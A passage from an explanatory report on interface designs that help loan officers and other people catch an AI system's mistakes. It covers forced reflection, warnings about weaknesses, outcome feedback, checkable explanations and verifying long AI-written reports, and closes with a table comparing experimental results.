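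A bank could also use confidence to decide when to apply forcing. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A 30-second wait on all 100 applications would add 50 minutes to the officer's work. Applying it only to the 50 less certain ones would add 25 minutes and, in the favourable example above, still cover 18 of the 20 errors.

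### Telling people where the system is weak

If the bank knows about a weakness that the system's confidence doesn't reflect, it could put a note on the screen, such as "This system often underestimates what seasonal workers earn." The bank could find such weaknesses by going through past mistakes by hand or by training a second, simple model to predict when the system fails.

Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that explaining the AI's weaknesses helped people using AI support in a task that changed as they worked. This makes sense because players of the assembly-line game learned Marvin's weak spots through losses that a warning would have spared them. The note about unusual apartments in the price experiments helped in a similar way.

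People can overreact to a warning. Suppose the system is wrong about 30 of 100 seasonal workers, and the officer overrides all 100 decisions. He corrects 30 errors but makes 70 correct decisions wrong. When each decision has only two possible outcomes, overriding a whole group without checking reduces errors only if the system is wrong about more than half of it. The warning is useful for choosing which files to check. In the cooking-video experiment, students who saw the system's weaknesses first later underestimated its strengths, which suggests that the risk of overreacting is real.

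Warnings also cover only the weaknesses that somebody has found. The bank has to revise them whenever an update changes the system's errors.

### Practice with the right answers

Outcome feedback could let people discover the weaknesses for themselves. Ahn and colleagues, in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), a preprint that became a conference paper in 2024, compared feedback with explanations of the model. They measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's:

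weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight is 0.5 if the officer first estimates an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, the system estimates it at 40%, and he settles on 50%. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it.

In each of two experiments, feedback raised the weight people gave the AI's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Explanations had a smaller effect, which depended on how the researchers handled cases where the person and the AI already nearly agreed. It made no difference whether the explanations covered single predictions or the whole model. The researchers had not expected feedback to matter more than explanations.

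This affects how much people rely on the AI, and relying on it more helps only when its estimate is better than theirs. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, for example, feedback protected people from a consistently bad adviser but left them more exposed to a good adviser's first mistake.

To catch individual errors, people need feedback that links the AI's mistakes to something they can see. In decision-by-decision data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI over time when they had informative signals, but not otherwise.

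A bank that wanted to train its officers this way would also have trouble finding practice cases. It could include bad approvals but few wrong rejections, because it rarely discovers those. It could find more by granting loans to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but some of them would default.

### Explanations built for checking

Forcing can make the officer spend longer on an explanation that gives him nothing to check. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related objection, that these designs still explain only the machine's own decision. The paper proposes to build support around the hypotheses that a person is considering. For a loan, the officer might compare two possibilities on one screen:

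| | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| She will repay | She has never missed a payment | Debt payments take 45% of her income |
| She will default | She has been in her job for eight months | She worked in the same trade for six years before |

He now has to weigh the evidence himself, and the screen shows him the outcome that a single explanation would leave out. However, he has more to read, and he may treat the two sides as equally strong because they take up equal space, although one missed fact could outweigh everything else in the table.

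Other designs shorten the check. A link can take a loan officer from "debt payments take 45% of income" to the relevant line in the applicant's bank statement. Or the system can show the one step the decision depends on, such as "This rejection assumes that her income is 4,000 dollars a month." If the officer can see that she earns 5,500, he can discard the decision without reading further.

The highlighted route in the mazes and the written explanations for the law questions give some support to this approach. But in both tasks, people could determine the right answer by checking carefully, which isn't possible for many lending decisions.

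### Answers too long to read in full

When a language model writes a ten-page report on a business that wants a loan, forcing is hard to apply, because a loan officer who had to answer first would have to write the report himself. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* treats as an open question whether forcing works when people use AI-generated text to write their own.

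Suppose the report makes 40 factual claims, two of them wrong, and the officer has time to check ten. If he picks them at random, he has a 44% chance of checking at least one of the wrong claims. If links to the sources cut the time for each check to a third, he can check 30, and the chance rises to 94%. This assumes that he opens the links and notices when a source doesn't support the claim. Links also can't show him what the report left out, such as a lawsuit against the business.

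He could do even better if he knew which claims the recommendation depended on. If it depends on the business having renewed its largest contract, he should look that up before checking the founding date.

The system can also divide its work into parts before it writes anything. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which a language model broke a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made them better at verifying and steering the results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* applies cognitive forcing to the plan that an AI proposes before it helps with a piece of writing. A plan is short enough to read in full, and users can correct a bad assumption before it affects the text. The finished text still needs some checks, because it can contain errors even if the plan is sound.

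### Comparing the designs

In the table, each arrow points from the simpler design to the one being tested. The experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so the table is not a ranking of the designs. A blank cell means there is no comparable figure.

| Design | Wrong advice | Right advice followed | Time per case | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing (meals) | Corrected: 8% → 27% | About 72% → 67% (estimated) | 30-second delay in one version | 3.78 → 3.62 out of 5, not significant |
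| Answering first (aliens, no timer) | Followed: 41% → 36% | | 76 → 79 seconds | |
| Probabilities (law questions) | Corrected: 27.5% → 35.0% | 62.5% → 55.0% | | |
| Warning about weaknesses | | | | |
| Feedback, adviser always wrong before | Followed: 48% → 21% | | | |
| Feedback, adviser always right before | Followed: 38% → 67% | | | |
| Written explanation (law questions) | Corrected: 27.5% → 47.5% | 62.5% → 89.2% | | |
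| Highlighted route (mazes) | Followed less often in hard mazes | | | Worth about 19 credits more than written directions |

Several of these results appeared in more than one experiment. Ahn and colleagues found the effect of feedback on reliance in two experiments, and partial explanations reduced overreliance in two tasks. Answering first helped in the alien experiment and, as one of the forcing designs, in the meal experiment, but forcing clearly failed in the psychiatric study, where the setting was closer to professional work. The gains from written explanations on the law questions and from stated confidence in the diabetes study each come from a single small experiment.
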